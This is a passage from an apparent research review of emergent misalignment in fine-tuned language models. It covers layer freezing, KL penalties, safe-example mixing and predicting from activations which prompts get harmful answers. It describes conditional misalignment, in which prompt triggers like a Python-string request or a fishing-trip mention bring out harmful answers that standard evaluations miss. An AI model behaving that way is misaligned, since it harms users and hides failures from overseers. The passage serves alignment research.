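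This is weak evidence about weight penalties in general, because training was too short for weight decay to have much effect. With Mukherjee and colleagues' basic settings of 2,048 examples and a batch size of 16, training lasts 128 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the decay multiplies each weight by 0.99999 per step, which shrinks it by only about 0.1% over the whole run. Weight decay also pulls weights towards zero, and they did not test a penalty that pulls weights towards their original values, which helped to preserve robustness in fine-tuned image models.

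Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for settings that would reduce general misalignment while fitting the training data equally well. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice while raising and lowering the learning rate in several patterns, but none produced a meaningful improvement. In most of their experiments, general misalignment rose as training loss fell.

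*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about simple training settings. It reports that stopping early avoids emergent misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of performance on the training task. For models that developers can fine-tune only through a company's interface, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

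Such large gains are hard to reconcile with a fixed line. If the in-domain rate fell from 80% to 72%, a loss of a tenth, and the slope were 0.8, a general rate of 20% would fall only to about 15%. One possible explanation is that "task performance" measures something other than the rate of harmful answers. The studies also disagree about which models develop the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models and associates it with models of over 200 billion weights, while Kaczér and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues produced it in much smaller ones.

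### Training only the later layers

Mukherjee and colleagues did find one way to lower the slope for unsafe advice, which is to train only the network's last three layers and freeze the rest. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this gave a lower slope than training all layers for each of ten pairs of domains, by a median of 0.28 and always by more than 0.13.

With a lower slope, the same rise in unsafe medical answers comes with a smaller rise in unsafe do-it-yourself answers. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when training changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. As an illustration, assume both lines pass through the point where 2.3% of answers are unsafe in each domain, which is a probit of −2. If the unsafe share of medical answers rose to 84%, the medical probit would rise by 3. With a slope of 0.63, the do-it-yourself probit would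 rise by 1.89, to −0.11, and 46% of do-it-yourself answers would be unsafe. With a slope of 0.37, it would rise to −0.89, and 19% would be unsafe.

This comparison ignores differences in the intercept, so Mukherjee and colleagues also matched pairs of runs whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points. In each pair, one run trained only the first three layers and the other only the last three. When both had in-domain rates of at least 50%, the run that trained the last three layers gave fewer unsafe answers outside the domain in 94% of comparisons, and the median difference was 28 points. Across all in-domain rates, the median difference was only about 2 points, because models with low in-domain rates have little unsafe behaviour to transfer.

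The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy. The lines for the first and last layers were nearly the same, and the rates inside and outside the training domain were about equal. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that the models treat other domains like the training domain.

Training later layers can also limit useful generalisation. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and other languages. Training later layers again gave lower slopes, meaning that improvements on the training task carried over less. Freezing the early layers would reduce how widely a model generalises whatever it learns, harmful or not.

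The reason for the effect is unknown. In a test on one model, adding an "unsafe" direction to the features had the most effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. If the reason were just that later layers have less influence on broad behaviour, adding the direction should have had broader effects in early layers than in late ones.

### Whether the KL penalty changes the line

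Mukherjee and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, but a rough calculation can compare their study with that of Kaczér and colleagues. Neither group makes this calculation, which estimates whether the penalty reduced general misalignment by more than its effect on in-domain learning would predict.

With the penalty, in-domain misalignment fell from 51.73% to 35.77%, a drop of 0.41 in probits (from 0.04 to −0.36). A steeper line predicts a larger fall in general misalignment, so this estimate uses a steep slope of 1.15, which Mukherjee and colleagues measured from medical to sports advice in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct when they trained only its first three layers. The probit for general misalignment should then fall by 1.15 × 0.41 = 0.47, from Φ⁻¹(0.1975) = −0.85 to −1.32, which corresponds to about 9%. The actual rate was 1.58%. With the same model's slope for training all layers, 0.82, the prediction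 is about 12%.

On these figures, the KL penalty reduced learning and also changed the relationship between in-domain learning and general misalignment. The weaker penalty halved general misalignment without reducing the in-domain rate, which also suggests that the relationship changed.

However, the result depends heavily on how one treats incoherent answers. Without an intervention, the judge marked 32.07% of the medical answers as incoherent, compared with 3.54% with the KL penalty. The share was 0.04% before fine-tuning, and it rose along with the bad advice. Some of the incoherent answers may therefore have been dangerous advice that made little sense to the judge. If so, the penalty reduced in-domain learning by more than the figures above suggest.

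Counting only coherent answers, in-domain misalignment fell from 76% to 37%, a drop of 1.04 in probits. General misalignment started at 22%, so a slope of 1.15 predicts a final rate of about 2.5%, and a slope of 0.82 predicts about 5%. The actual rate was 1.6%, which is close to the first prediction. The KL penalty may still have reduced general misalignment by more than the line predicts, but the difference is much smaller than in the first calculation, and perhaps there is none.

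The case for safe examples doesn't have this problem. With the selected examples, in-domain misalignment among coherent answers was 77%, slightly higher than without them, while general misalignment fell from 22% to 1.7%. If general misalignment increased linearly with in-domain misalignment, it would have risen slightly instead.

Differences between the studies limit what comparing them can show. Kaczér and colleagues measured general misalignment with open-ended questions, while Mukherjee and colleagues asked for advice in particular fields. The judges also applied different standards. Mukherjee and colleagues classified about 547,000 of their answers under two sets of instructions. They found 25.4% unsafe under their own instructions, but only 4.3% under those from the original research on emergent misalignment, which Kaczér and colleagues also followed. The lines had similar slopes under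 both sets of instructions, but the rates are not comparable.

The small number of questions is another source of error. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a larger benchmark, notes that evaluations typically use at most about fifty questions, and some use fewer than ten, so the measured rate depends on which questions are chosen. It also found that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ greatly in the kinds of harmful behaviour they show.

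Zhang and colleagues' experiments with learning rates show that this error can be large enough for a training setting to look like a remedy only because the test is small. They looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data better and was also better aligned. On the 24 prompts that Kaczér and colleagues used, the largest alignment advantage was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between about 1 and 4 points.

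### Safe examples can hide misalignment

Adding safe examples has a weakness that standard questions do not reveal. The model can learn to behave badly only when a prompt resembles the harmful examples, because this rule fits all of the mixed data, while "give good answers" fits only the safe examples. A model that learned this rule would answer ordinary questions well but might answer badly when a question resembles the harmful examples in some irrelevant way.

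Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions with up to 90% insecure code in the mixture. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the insecure code examples.

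| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, with Python instruction | GPT-4.1, with Python instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Even 5% insecure code was enough to cause some misalignment with this instruction. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*.

A subject can also act as a trigger. In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model showed no misalignment on standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The model was also no less accurate on a truthfulness test, so an ordinary check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

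Training on the harmful data first and harmless conversations afterwards did not remove the misalignment either. After 10,000 harmless examples, models could pass the standard evaluation but still give misaligned answers to prompts with hints of code. Inoculation prompting left a similar weakness, because harmless instructions that resembled the one used in training, or even meant the opposite, could trigger bad behaviour. The effect was smaller, but did not disappear, when the model had generated the training answers itself or the examples included reasoning.

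These results are a reason to be cautious about the 1.48% that Kaczér and colleagues measured with selected safe examples. About 95% of their training data was harmful, so the closest comparison in the table is the 90% mixture. They tested general questions and medical questions, but do not report testing general questions with a medical flavour, where conditional misalignment would be most likely. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, so it is unknown whether one would leave the same weakness.

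Dubiński and colleagues still consider such interventions worthwhile, because they often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and reduce it on prompts with a trigger. But a model that shows no misalignment on standard questions has not necessarily learned a harmless rule.

### Predicting the outcome from the original model

Emergent misalignment produces many more harmful answers to some questions than to others. If this variation depends on the model's state before fine-tuning, a developer might be able to identify the questions most affected in advance.

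Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the original model's *activations*, the internal features it computes while reading a question. They measured how strongly each question's activations pointed along each of 150 random directions. They then used *lasso* regression to predict from these 150 numbers how harmless the answers to that question would be after fine-tuning. Lasso regression penalises the absolute size of each weight and sets many weights to exactly zero.

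The predictions explained about 20% to 50% of the variation on questions left out of the fit. According to slides by Zhang and colleagues, the typical error was 3 to 7.5 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than from predicting the average score for every question. Predictions based on activations from the model before any safety training also worked.

So the original model influences which questions get bad answers, but at least half of the variation comes from other sources. Zhang and colleagues fitted each regression to scores from a model they had already fine-tuned, so it can predict that model's behaviour on further questions but not the effects of fine-tuning on a new dataset.

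Part of the remaining variation probably comes from how the training questions relate to the test questions. Fine-tuning changed the activations for both kinds of question in similar directions. The more a test question's original activations overlapped with those of the training questions, the more similar the changes were. In one middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. At the final layer, it explained only 26%. The pattern is similar to a Gaussian process, where a training example has more influence on a new input when the kernel value for the pair is higher. These experiments used only Qwen models, trained with LoRA.

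Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the training data seem harmless. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public website. The highest-rated answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most down-voted ones. Kaczér and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they trained the 7-billion-weight model on secure code, which raised general misalignment from 0.08% to 1.34%. Fine-tuning may therefore cause some of the misalignment by undoing part of the model's earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

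If the original model acts as a prior, another approach is to improve that model first. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tried this by changing the pretraining text about AI, for example by adding more text in which AI systems behave well. It reports that this made the models less misaligned before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, all four models showed emergent misalignment, and the better starting point gave no meaningful protection.
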